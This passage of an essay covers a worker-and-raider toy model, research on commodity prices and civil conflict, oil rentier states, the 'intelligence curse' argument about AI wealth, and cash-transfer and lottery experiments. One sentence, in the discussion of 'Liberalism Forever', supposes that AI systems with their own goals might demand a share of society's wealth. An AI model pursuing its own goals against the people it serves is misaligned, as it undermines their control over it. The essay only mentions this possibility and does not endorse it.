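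A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A valley has an oil field that needs no workers and 100 men who can either pick coffee for a daily wage or join a band of raiders. The raiders steal a tenth of all income and share it equally. Men switch occupations until both pay the same. If the wage is $10 a day and the oil brings in $1,000 a day, this happens with 20 raiders. The other 80 men earn $800, so total income is $1,800. The raiders take $180, or $9 each, and the workers also have $9 each after losing a tenth of their wages.

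| | Daily wage | Daily oil income | Total daily income | Raiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10 | $1,000 | $1,800 | 20 |
| Coffee wages double | $20 | $1,000 | $2,700 | 15 |
| Oil income doubles | $10 | $2,000 | $2,700 | 30 |
| Both double | $20 | $2,000 | $3,600 | 20 |

The valley becomes equally rich whether coffee wages or oil income doubles, but doubling oil income also doubles the number of raiders. If both double, or even rise a thousandfold, the number of raiders stays the same. Only the ratio of oil income to wages matters, just as only the ratios between payoffs mattered when Drexler's two parties were deciding whether to fight.

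Dal Bó and Dal Bó's result holds only if conflict is more labour-intensive than the economy as a whole. The valley meets this condition because raiding takes only men, while the economy also has an oil field. Colombia's war met it too, since armed groups needed thousands of rural recruits.

### Evidence from other countries

Hundreds of studies have looked for links between commodity prices and armed conflict, and prominent ones disagree. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) combined the results of 46 natural experiments. Like the Colombian study, these use price changes that originate outside the places they examine. On average, price changes had no effect on conflict, but higher prices for agricultural goods reduced it and higher oil prices increased it.

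The table gives the estimates from a 2020 draft by Blair and colleagues. Each figure is the change in conflict, in standard deviations, when prices rise by one standard deviation. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Commodity | Fixed-effects average | Random-effects average |
|---|---|---|
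| All types together | −0.001 (p = 0.619) | 0.004 (p = 0.223) |
| Agricultural goods | −0.021 (p < 0.001) | −0.009 (p = 0.165) |
| Oil | 0.010 (p = 0.001) | 0.010 (p = 0.001) |
| Minerals that people mine by hand | 0.004 (p = 0.027) | 0.004 (p = 0.071) |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 0.000 (p = 0.896) | 0.003 (p = 0.402) |

The estimates look small because conflict varies for many other reasons. Blair and colleagues calculate that, with the agricultural estimate of −0.021, the 190 percent rise in the coffee price in the 1990s would mean 55 percent fewer attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia.

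The two columns report different kinds of average. A fixed-effects average gives the most weight to the most precise studies and describes the average effect in the places they covered. A random-effects average assumes that the true effect varies from place to place and estimates the mean of those effects, so it is the better guide to a place nobody has studied. In the random-effects column, the agricultural effect is less than half as large and is no longer statistically significant. The opportunity cost effect therefore seems real in some places, but we can't count on it everywhere. The oil effect is the same in both columns, though it is based on only 13 estimates.

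Some of the variation fits the theory, because not all farming needs many workers. Blair and colleagues cite research in which higher banana prices worsened conflict only where large plantations grew the fruit.

Digging diamonds and gold by hand takes a lot of labour, so according to the theory higher prices should reduce conflict, but they increase it. Blair and colleagues attribute this to how easy these minerals are to loot, since a few men can carry off a fortune in diamonds, and diamond fields can be too large to guard. Even income from labour can therefore increase violence if it is easy enough to steal. McGuirk and Burke (2017), in *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa*, found that higher food prices reduced fighting over territory in food-producing areas but increased fighting over the food itself.

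### Full-scale civil wars

Most of these studies count smaller conflicts as well as civil wars. In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) found no effect of export price changes on the outbreak of new conflicts, even for large changes in high-risk countries. Higher prices were weakly associated with shorter, less deadly wars. Bazzi and Blattman think this is because governments with more revenue can fight rebels better and individuals have less reason to keep fighting. In a 2011 version of the paper, they had warned that errors and publication bias, journals' preference for positive results, had probably distorted research on the subject. Blair and colleagues later looked for signs of publication bias in the natural experiments and found none.

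In *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, Ciccone (2025) reanalyzed Bazzi and Blattman's data on 118 low- and middle-income countries between 1957 and 2007 and traced their null result for farm prices to how they had built their price index. Each country's index is an average of world prices, weighted by how much of each good the country exports. Bazzi and Blattman updated the weights as exports changed. If farmers abandon their coffee because they expect a war, the index changes even though world prices have not. Ciccone kept each country's weights fixed, so only prices could change the index.

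With fixed weights, a one-standard-deviation rise in agricultural prices over three years made a civil war about 30 percent less likely to start. The effect was larger in sub-Saharan Africa after 1980. With changing weights, the estimated effects were generally less than half as large and not statistically significant. When Ciccone used only the price of each country's main agricultural export, the result for the whole period wasn't significant either.

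Ciccone's argument for fixed weights is convincing, and his findings make it more likely that the opportunity cost effect applies to full-scale civil wars. They give much less support to the rapacity effect. His combined index of oil, gas, metals and minerals mostly had no clear effect on the outbreak of war, although combining these commodities may have hidden differences between them.

### Why poor countries have more civil wars

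Civil wars are much more common in poor countries than in rich ones. Two plausible explanations are that low wages make it cheap to recruit rebels, and that poor governments often lack the police, soldiers and roads to stop a small rebellion from growing. If either is right, getting richer should make a country safer.

But this correlation doesn't show that poverty causes civil war. The threat of war can drive away investors before fighting starts, and a government that excludes an ethnic group could cause both poverty and rebellion. The price studies avoid most of these problems, but they measure the effects of only a few good or bad years.

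In the valley example, the number of raiders doesn't fall if wages and seizable income grow at the same rate, so higher income alone can't explain why rich countries have so few civil wars. As countries industrialised, wages rose and governments grew stronger at the same time, so it is unclear from the international record which of these kept the peace.

### AI income and the value of labour

AI could raise total income while making human labour worth less. Suppose machines in the valley produce $3,000 a day and the wage falls from $10 to $5. Total income would rise from $1,800 to $3,150, but the number of raiders would rise from 20 to 70. If Zuckerberg is right that AI will increase employment, wages could rise too and the outcome would be much better. Under this mechanism, whether AI wealth leads to violence depends on what happens to wages and on how easy the wealth is to seize.

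Governments could replace lost wages with payments to citizens. In the valley, a payment to everybody would not change the number of raiders, because a man gets it whether he works or raids. A payment of about $14 a day to non-raiders only would bring the number back to 20 and cost $1,120 of the machines' $3,000. In a real country, this would mean withholding payments from people who join armed groups, but a government with that power could also withhold them from peaceful opponents by calling them rebels.

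Unconditional payments would probably help more than the example suggests. The valley example leaves out the risk of being killed that real fighters face, and a person who already lives comfortably has less reason to take that risk. Payments would also remove one reason to join the FARC, which fed and clothed its members.

Colombia had its own scheme to protect coffee growers. The national coffee federation guaranteed them a minimum price, paid for by a fund financed by taxes on coffee exports. The slump bankrupted the fund, and the federation had to give up the guarantee in 2001, when growers most needed it. The government then paid them a direct subsidy. Payments to people who lose their jobs to AI could be more reliable, because the money would come from a growing industry.

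It would also help if AI wealth were hard to seize. Ciccone cites a study by Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei in which higher oil prices escalated conflict in countries with a lot of oil on land but reduced it in those with a lot offshore, where rebels can't easily reach it. Data centres are on land, but a militia that captured one would still need electricity, engineers and paying customers, whereas it can sell stolen crude on the black market. The money is more vulnerable once it leaves the data centre. Colombia's paramilitaries could profit from oil without running a well, by robbing the town hall that received the royalties. Taxes on AI would be vulnerable in the same way if they passed through weak local governments, and Dube and Vargas recommend closer supervision of such revenue.

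Automated policing could reduce plunder even if wages stayed low. If cameras and patrol drones cut the raiders' share of the valley's income from 10 percent to 2 percent, there would be only 14 raiders at the same $5 wage. This would be peace in the narrow sense of less violence. The workers would gain only what they no longer lost to theft, and whoever controlled the drones could take far more from them than the raiders had.

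The comparison with Colombia is weakest for rich, peaceful countries. The countries in Blair and colleagues' studies were on average only 40 percent as rich as the world as a whole, and Colombia already had armed groups that were recruiting. A country like Denmark has no guerrilla army for people to join if they lose their jobs to AI. A rise in crime is more likely there than civil war, and Dube and Vargas cite American research which found that higher wages keep people out of crime. The coffee slump was also temporary and hit some regions much harder than others, so it isn't evidence of how people would react to a permanent fall in the value of labour everywhere.

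AI could also make fighting less labour-intensive, and then Dal Bó and Dal Bó's key requirement might no longer hold. Good coffee wages made it harder for Colombia's armed groups to find recruits, but a group that fought mainly with autonomous weapons would need few recruits. Wages would then have less effect on whether wars happen. There would still be wealth to seize, and a small group with enough machines could try to take it without recruiting thousands of people.

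## Oil states: wealth that does not depend on workers

Colombia's oil boom brought royalties to the towns that produced the oil but did not measurably raise wages there. In some countries, oil pays for most of the national government, though few people work to produce it. Political scientists call these countries *rentier states* because they rely on income from a resource rather than taxes on their people's work. How these states treat their citizens is the nearest thing to evidence about how governments would behave if AI did most of the work.

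### How oil revenue frees a government from its people

A government funded by taxes has a financial reason to make its people productive. Suppose schooling a child costs the government $10,000 and raises her lifetime earnings by $50,000. If the government takes 30 percent of earnings in tax, it gets back $15,000, which is $5,000 more than it spent. If all its revenue comes from oil, it gets nothing back. It may still pay for her schooling out of kindness or to stay popular, but it loses no revenue by not educating her.

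Taxpayers also have something to bargain with. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, recalls the argument that people in early modern England and France demanded representation because their kings were trying to raise taxes. A government with enough oil can tax people lightly or not at all, so they have less reason to ask how it spends its money. It can hand out jobs and subsidies to keep them content, and spend money to stop independent business groups and associations from forming. If people still want a say, it can afford more soldiers and police. Oil also makes a country rich without creating the skilled and specialised workforce that, according to modernization theory, pushes for democracy.

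Some specialists doubt parts of this account. Ross cites John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had caused revolts but not pressure for democracy.

### Whether oil hinders democracy

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He examined whether a country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its democracy score, from 0 to 10, five years later. He controlled for its earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. In a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were about 45 percent of the economy, oil lowered the score by 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm goods did not lower the score, as the theory predicts, because farming employs many people and brings the state little revenue.

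His evidence on why oil has this effect is weaker. If low taxes were the reason, the effect should shrink once the analysis accounts for taxes, but it shrank by only 17 percent. Accounting for government consumption reduced it by 7 percent, and accounting for military spending by 6 percent. These measures are crude, but they leave most of the link between oil and dictatorship unexplained.

Ross also mostly compared countries with one another, and oil states may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to oil. In a footnote, he reported that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he gave each country its own baseline. Acemoglu and colleagues later used the same method to question the effect of income.

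Haber and Menaldo (2011) based a broad challenge on this weakness in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Using data going back to 1800, they compared countries with their own past. They graphed 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, and democracy fell as resource income rose in only eight. The two rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In their analysis of 163 countries, higher oil income went with slightly more democracy.

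Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reproduced that last result from the same data and then showed that it hid a change around 1980. No country produced $100 of oil per person a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries of data contain little information about oil. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies also kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. According to one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

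The timing fits the rentier theory, which is about money that reaches the state. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo's 53 graphs had no comparison group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries moved much further toward democracy.

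The size of the effect is less certain. Andersen and Ross gave each country its own baseline and allowed the effect of oil to change in 1980. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person then lowered a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. When they placed the change in 1984 instead, the drop was 4.7 points. They think both figures are too low because the averages include democracies, which oil may not harm. They also say they can't prove that nationalisation caused the change.

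Other researchers have looked for variation in oil wealth that politics could not have caused. In *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, Cassidy (2019) used the location of sedimentary basins, the areas of rock where petroleum can form. He found that oil raises income but increases corruption, holds back democracy and leaves governments less able to collect taxes. In *Revisiting the Resource Curse*, Ramsay used natural disasters that moved the world oil price. He found that the resulting changes in oil revenue affected democracy about as much as changes in national income do.

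Ross (2015) reports in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* that Ahmadov's meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil has a robust negative effect on democracy. Ross adds that since 1960 no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic. But *Oil and Democracy* argues that industrialisation shapes both oil revenue and democracy, and that oil may even be a blessing. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, think the field may be further from consensus than a decade earlier.

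The evidence that oil has helped dictatorships survive since about 1980 is fairly strong, though the effect may be small. There is much less evidence that oil destroys democracies.

 Ross's 2015 review found that studies of existing democracies disagree: some report that oil makes them more stable, others that it makes no difference.

Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil Discoveries and Democracy* helps explain the disagreement. It compares each of 12 countries whose oil discoveries peaked in the 1970s or later with a weighted mix of countries without such discoveries, chosen so that the mix matched the oil country beforehand. Most of the 12 ended up less democratic than their comparisons, but those that had been highly democratic before the peak were unaffected. Guyana began pumping oil in 2019, and Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that oil has not fundamentally changed the country's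 politics, though a few years are too short to settle the matter.

### Kuwait, Norway and Alaska

Averages over many countries don't show what life is like for people whose government hardly needs their taxes. Kuwait, Norway and Alaska all earned a lot of oil money per person, but they used it very differently.

| | Kuwait | Norway | Alaska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government before oil | A ruling family that relied on merchants for revenue | An established democracy | A democratic state within the US |
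| Main use of the money | Public jobs, subsidies and free services for citizens | An investment fund that supports the national budget | An investment fund that supports the state budget and pays a yearly dividend |
| Personal income tax | None | Yes | Federal only, since 1980 |
| Who decides how to spend it | The emir and his ministers | Parliament | The governor and legislature |

Kuwait's rulers once depended on merchants, who paid customs duties and expected a say in return. In 1938, the year prospectors struck oil, leading merchants set up an elected council that tried to take control of state revenue. The ruler dissolved it within months. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil then made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants.

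Kuwaiti citizens have free schooling and health care, and most of those with jobs work for the state. They also had the most assertive parliament in the Gulf, though political parties had no legal standing. In May 2024, the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, on which many of these benefits depend.

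Foreigners make up about 70 percent of Kuwait's residents and do most of the work in private companies. They can't vote, their right to stay usually depends on an employer, and the government can deport them. Kuwait's economy would stop without them, but this gives them little political influence because the government can replace them with other migrants. Citizens receive most of the benefits, although the economy needs their work much less.

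Norway found its first large oil field in 1969. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway had by then been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service, little corruption, working courts and a critical press. Norway put its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad. The fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in April 2025, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian, and passed $2 trillion later that year. A guideline limits government withdrawals to about 3 percent a year.

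Norway's government still needs its people, however. Drago and Laine put oil's share of government revenue at about 30 percent, so most of the money comes from elsewhere, including taxes on people's work. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well while it needs its workers, but not what would happen if it stopped needing them.

Alaska had been a state for nine years when companies found oil at Prudhoe Bay in 1968. In 1976, voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, whose principal the legislature can't spend. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The state's first plan gave more to people who had lived there longer, but the US Supreme Court struck it down.

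The dividend became the central dispute in Alaskan politics. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. When oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising much larger dividends, and the next year he vetoed over $400 million of spending, including a large part of the state university's funding. After protests and a campaign to recall him, he restored some of the money. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, less than a third of what the old formula would have paid.

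Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, but only an ordinary law set out the dividend, and politicians overrode it when money ran short. The struggle over shares continued despite equal payments, which gave every voter a personal stake in it and set people who wanted a bigger cheque against people who wanted better schools. But Alaskans fought this out through elections, vetoes and lawsuits, and whoever lost could try again at the next election.

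### What was in place before the money came

Norway and Alaska had elected governments and independent courts before oil, while Kuwait had a ruler constrained mainly by his need for the merchants' money. Oil removed that need, but it didn't remove the elections and courts in Norway and Alaska, which didn't depend on who paid for the government. Masi and Ricciuti's results fit this explanation, but their sample of 12 countries is too small to rule out others. Norway was also fairly rich before oil, and Alaska could hardly have become a dictatorship inside the United States.

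Earlier institutions don't explain why some autocrats share the money. Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, because the president's circle kept most of the wealth. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during an armed rebellion.

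Ordinary people therefore did well where they could vote out the government or frighten it. If AI wealth follows this pattern, how well they do will depend largely on the condition of democratic institutions when that wealth arrives. V-Dem's sharp downgrade of the United States for 2025 is bad news because many of the leading AI companies are American.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AI could put every country in the position of an oil state. In their account, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, starting with junior staff and moving up. Profits go to those who own the AI, the chips, the land and the energy. Governments come to rely on taxing these companies, so spending on schools, health care or support for the unemployed no longer earns governments a return. People without jobs also lose the leverage their work gave them.

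If corporate taxes rise towards the share of government revenue that oil provides in oil states, governments are coming to depend on companies instead of workers. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country, whereas oil supplied about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

The loss of the financial motive carries over most directly from oil to AI. In the schooling example, the government gets its $15,000 only if the pupil's education raises her earnings. If AI does the jobs she would have trained for, that return falls towards zero, whether the state's revenue comes from oil or AI.

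In some respects, AI could make rulers even less dependent on their people than oil has. Oil states still need people to run ministries and to serve as police and soldiers, and AI could do much of that work. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Drago and Laine point out that Saudi Arabia has tried to reform its treatment of women while diversifying its economy, and they see no comparable pressure on a state that gets its income from AI. They also expect surveillance and drones to make revolt much harder, which would remove the threat of revolt that made Oman's ruler generous.

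Other steps of the argument apply less well to AI. Oil states usually own their oil, but private companies own most AI, so governments would have to tax it. An oil field can't move, which is one reason Norway can tax oil profits at 78 percent. AI companies can build data centres in another country, and Drago and Laine warn that a state that taxes them heavily to support its citizens could fall behind its rivals. Oil states also sell mainly to foreigners, whereas AI companies have many customers at home. If those customers lose their incomes, the companies lose sales, though Drago and Laine think firms could increasingly trade with one another and with the very rich.

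Drago and Laine's prediction that states will stop investing in people doesn't fit the Gulf very well. Kuwait and Oman built schools and hospitals although they had little need for their citizens' taxes. Drago and Laine reply that such generosity is unstable, because a ruler who gives in to threats can return to repression. Kuwait's recent history supports a narrower version of their worry. Its government kept providing for most citizens while it took away their parliament, and it could exclude people from those benefits by revoking their citizenship. People in an AI economy could likewise be comfortable without any control over whether that continues.

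### The argument of "Liberalism Forever"

*Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 paper by Goldstein and Salib, argues that markets and democratic government can cope with AI as they coped with industrialization. Karl Marx saw that factories were pushing down wages and concentrating capital, and predicted a crisis. Instead, wages rose, political power spread and democracies built welfare states. Goldstein and Salib think that people who predict disaster from AI repeat Marx's mistake by projecting a real danger into the future without allowing for how institutions will respond. They are replying to *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, but their argument also applies to Drago and Laine.

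They expect voters who lose their jobs to demand redistribution, and to get it because nearly everyone would be in the same position. They also use *selectorate theory*, in which leaders' spending depends on how many supporters they need. Suppose a government has $1,000 to spend on 100 people, and could use it for a public service worth $30 to each of them. A leader who needs 51 supporters could pay each of them only about $20, so the public service wins more support. A leader who needs only five supporters can win more support by paying them $200 each and giving everyone else nothing.

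The result in this example is the same whether the $1,000 comes from wages, oil or AI. This is a strong reply to the claim that governments must neglect people they can't tax, and it fits Norway and Alaska. But the example assumes that the number of necessary supporters is fixed. A president who ignores an election today needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials. If AI can do their work, he may need only a few people, and the same theory predicts that he will look after those few.

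Goldstein and Salib also deny that a state living on taxes from AI would be a rentier state. They point out that Hazem Beblawi's definition, which Middle East specialists widely accept, requires the income to come from abroad. A government that taxes AI companies at home depends on the owners to keep producing and paying. If redistribution lets ordinary people buy shares in AI, the government will depend on a large part of the public. This works if ownership spreads before people lose their other sources of influence. If it doesn't, the government will depend on a few owners, much as Kuwait's rulers once depended on a few merchants.

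They argue that even if one company owned all the AI, voters could elect a government that would heavily regulate the company, or seize it and share out the proceeds. None of the three oil cases fully tests this. Norway and Alaska did take a large share of oil profits for the public, but neither relied on oil companies to run its army or its courts.

The industrial precedent has a similar weakness, because liberal institutions adapted to industry partly because workers had leverage, which Drago and Laine expect AI to remove. Few people could vote in early industrial Britain, and the vote spread while industry still needed workers. Goldstein and Salib describe a model by Acemoglu and Robinson in which elites extend the vote because they fear revolution. The vote is a more credible commitment than a promise of payments, since it is harder to take back.

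Goldstein and Salib doubt that this leverage will disappear. Cheap new weapons might give citizens more power to threaten the state, even if surveillance gives the state more power over them. They also suggest that AI systems with their own goals might demand a share of the wealth, though this would protect people only if people and the AI systems wanted the same things. Like Zuckerberg, they think human work might keep its value because AI could have more valuable things to do. They acknowledge that this argument fails if people and AI compete for the same scarce inputs, such as land or energy.

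Alaska offers some support for their confidence in the vote. Residents lost much of their dividend, but they could still elect a governor who promised to restore it and then try to recall him when he cut the university's funding. Kuwaitis who objected to losing their parliament could not express that in an election. Whether voters could control a company that the state relied on is still untested. When the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, the government didn't need the company's help to enforce the ruling. A government whose police and army ran on one company's AI might need that company's help to enforce a ruling against it.

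## People given money at random

Comparing the rich with the poor can't show whether people treat each other better once they have more money. Cesarini, Isen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, report that American men in the bottom tenth of incomes are 60 times as likely to receive a prison sentence within five years as men in the top tenth. In Sweden, where incomes are more equal and the welfare state is generous, the ratio is still 20. But men with low incomes also tend to have less schooling, and a criminal record makes it harder to find a well-paid job, so we can't infer from these ratios how much crime would fall if poor men had more money.

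Giving people money at random separates the effects of money from those of the traits that usually go with it. If researchers randomly choose who gets $1,000 a month, the people who get it will on average have had the same schooling and childhood as the people who don't. Any later difference between the groups must come from the money or from chance, and chance matters less as more people take part. Lotteries allow the same comparison because winning is random among people who hold the same number of tickets.

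### A thousand dollars a month

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped fund, ran a large American trial of this kind. Its published plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, limited the trial to people aged 21 to 40 with household incomes up to three times the federal poverty line. Of the 3,000 participants in Illinois and Texas, 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. Elizabeth Rhodes, who directed the research, said on the podcast *Why Is This Happening?* that the average household had an income of a little under $30,000, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 percent.

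*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found very few political effects. Recipients were no more likely to vote, according to official records. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, but the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as that correlation would suggest. Richer Americans are also more conservative about economic policy, but the money didn't make recipients more conservative in general. It also didn't change their trust in government, their support for democracy or how polarised they were.

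According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, recipients felt about 2 points warmer, on a scale from 0 to 100, towards both other racial groups and their own than the people who got $50 did. If security had reduced recipients' fear of outsiders, as Inglehart's theory suggests, warmth towards other groups should have risen more than warmth towards their own. Broockman and colleagues think recipients were in a better mood and so liked everybody a little more. Recipients also thought better of their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the money.

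These results count against Benjamin Friedman's view that people become more tolerant when they are getting ahead. Recipients suddenly became much better off compared with both their own past and their neighbours, the two comparisons Friedman describes, yet their political views hardly changed. Inglehart argued that people form their values before adulthood, and the youngest recipients were 21, so the trial is weaker evidence against his theory.

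The money also did little to change recipients' average views on taxes and on programmes for the poor. Although recipients as a group were working slightly less, there was some evidence that they came to see work as more important and became a little more willing to require it of people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor Americans.

### Who pays, and on what terms

Recipients in the American trial knew that the money didn't come from the government, and a Finnish experiment suggests that this matters. From January 2017 to December 2018, the Finnish state paid 2,000 unemployed people, chosen at random, €560 a month whatever they did. About 173,000 others stayed on ordinary unemployment benefits, which were worth about the same but stopped when people found work and could be lost if they stopped looking. Only recipients who found a job had more money than they would have had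 on ordinary benefits, because they kept the payment on top of their wages.

*Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024) found that the unconditional payment raised turnout in local elections by about 3 percentage points, from 36 percent, and by 6 to 8 points among people who vote only sometimes. Recipients also voted at a higher rate in a national election after the payments had ended, and they reported more trust in politics and in other people.

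Turnout rose among the recipients who stayed unemployed, but not among those who found jobs and so had more money. Hirvonen and colleagues treat this comparison cautiously, since people who find jobs differ from people who don't. But it suggests that Finns responded to how the state treated them, since they no longer had to prove to an official that they deserved the money.

Voting is a modest form of cooperation, since it takes a little time and one vote rarely decides anything. Still, the two experiments bear on plans for sharing AI wealth. A stipend from an AI company, one of the options Kalash describes, would resemble the American trial, in which recipients were glad of the money but felt no more involved in public life. A state payment might do more to keep people engaged in politics, if it came without supervision. But Finland has little stigma about welfare and high trust in officials,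 so the effect could be weaker elsewhere.

### Lottery winners and crime

Not stealing is also a form of cooperation, since a thief gains at someone else's expense. Cesarini and colleagues matched lottery players in Sweden and the United States to criminal records to see whether winning money made people more law-abiding. The Swedish data covered scratch cards, a subscription lottery and savings accounts that paid prizes at random, and included about 2,100 prizes worth more than $100,000 after tax. The researchers compared people only with others who had the same chance of winning a given amount, and they published their analysis plan before linking the Swedish lottery data to the crime data.

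The American tax records don't show how many tickets people bought, and people who win large prizes may play different games from people who win small ones. The researchers therefore compared winners of large and small prizes between 2011 and 2014, then subtracted the difference between large and small winners who would not win until eight years later. If big winners were already more likely to end up in prison for some other reason, the subtraction removes that difference.

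The table gives some of their estimates. The last column shows the largest fall in crime that the data could not rule out at the 95 percent confidence level.

| Group and outcome | Average risk | Change per $100,000 won | Largest fall not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish adults: conviction within seven years | 3.77% | +0.19 points | −0.11 points |
| Children of Swedish winners: conviction by age 25 | 10.78% | +0.06 points | −0.92 points |
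| Children of American winners: prison | 1.27% | +0.02 points | −0.06 points |

All three estimates are small increases that chance could easily explain. For Swedish adults, winning $100,000 could plausibly have cut the risk of conviction from 3.77 to 3.66 percent at most. American adults were also no less likely to go to prison after winning. In both countries, the results rule out an effect on adults as large as the correlation between income and crime. The estimates for Swedish children are too imprecise to rule out an effect that large.

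Winners can also afford better lawyers, who might have kept convictions down even if winners committed more crimes. The researchers checked this by looking at who was suspected of a crime in Sweden, and again found no effect. They also found none among players who had been poor or whose backgrounds suggested a high risk of offending.

The lottery results can be reconciled with the evidence from Colombia's coffee regions, because the opportunity cost effect depends on wages, and a lottery winner has her money however she spends her day. The results also fit the model well, since a payment to everybody in the imaginary valley of workers and raiders left the number of raiders unchanged. They make it less likely that unconditional payments would reduce violence more in a real country than they did in the valley, although burglary in Gothenburg is very different from civil war.

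Some earlier studies did find that giving poor people money reduced crime. Cesarini and colleagues point out that several of those payments came with conditions. Former prisoners, for example, would lose their support if they offended again. Conditional payments, like the one to non-raiders in the valley, give people a reason to obey the law apart from being richer.

Money may matter more where people are much poorer. *Intimate partner violence and women's economic preferences* (2025) reanalyses Haushofer and Shapiro's trial in Kenya, in which households received unconditional cash. Among 1,010 women living with a partner, the cash reduced physical and sexual violence at home. Much of such violence never reaches a court, so the Swedish and American records might have missed a similar effect.

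### How much of a windfall people give away

Giving money away is a bigger sacrifice than obeying the law, but some experiments have found recipients to be strikingly generous. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) studied 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States who each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors. On average, they spent more than $6,400 on "purchases that benefited others", including almost $1,700 for charity.

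The design probably encouraged some of this. Recipients had to spend the money within three months, so people who would otherwise have saved most of it had to find something to buy. They had also volunteered through Twitter for a mysterious experiment, and people who do that may not be typical. Half had to post about their spending on Twitter, while the other half kept it private. Both halves were about equally generous, which suggests that they weren't showing off to their followers. But even the private half knew that researchers would see how they used the gift.

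"Purchases that benefited others" is also a broad category. It includes a mother buying her son a bicycle, which she would do with her salary too. We can't tell whether the windfall made people more generous than usual without knowing how much of their ordinary income they spend on others.

In the guaranteed-income trial, recipients of $1,000 a month increased their spending on gifts, loans, charity and alimony by $22 a month, which OpenResearch describes as a 26 percent increase. They received $950 a month more than the comparison group, so about 2 percent of the extra money went to others in this way. The measure leaves out what they spent on their own children. Even so, poor people who get monthly payments and have rent to cover seem to behave quite differently from people who must spend $10,000 by spring.

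Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues varied the size of the windfall in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*. They asked 516 students at a Jesuit university in Spain what share of a lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. The prize was €5, €100 or €1,000. The students did not know the odds and could not change their answers afterwards. The table shows their answers alongside the results of the other two experiments.

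| Windfall | Recipients | Share that went to others |
|---|---|---|
| €5 prize | Spanish students | 48% |
| €100 prize | Spanish students | 26% |
| €1,000 prize | Spanish students | 22% |
| $10,000 to spend in three months | 200 people in seven countries | 64%, including 17% to charity |
| $1,000 a month for three years | Low-income Americans | About 2%, leaving out spending on their children |

Many students gave away all of a €5 prize, but only 2 percent gave away all of a €1,000 prize. About a tenth split the prize equally, whatever its size. The share who gave nothing was no higher at €1,000 than at €5. It was higher at €100, and Brañas-Garza and colleagues can't explain why. They had to run the €100 version online in the first week of Spain's lockdown, so its results aren't perfectly comparable with the others.

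The students stayed generous as the prize grew. The share they gave away fell by about a sixth between €100 and €1,000, and in the simplest comparison even that drop could be due to chance. If the share kept falling by a sixth with every further tenfold increase, students would still give away about 13 percent of €1 million. A similar share of the fortunes that Amodei expects AI to create would be an enormous sum. But no experiment has tested amounts close to these, and a student who promises part of a prize she may never win has an easier decision than a billionaire who already has the money. That is a reason for anyone who hopes to rely on the generosity of AI companies to get binding promises early, before the companies have the money.

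The experiment also changed only the size of the prize, while the students' wealth stayed the same. Half of €1,000 was a month's spending money for them, and half of €5 was the price of a cup of coffee. Abundance would increase people's wealth along with the sums at stake. Somebody with a thousand times a student's income might see €1,000 as small change and give it away as readily as the students gave away €5.

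### Whether rich people behave worse

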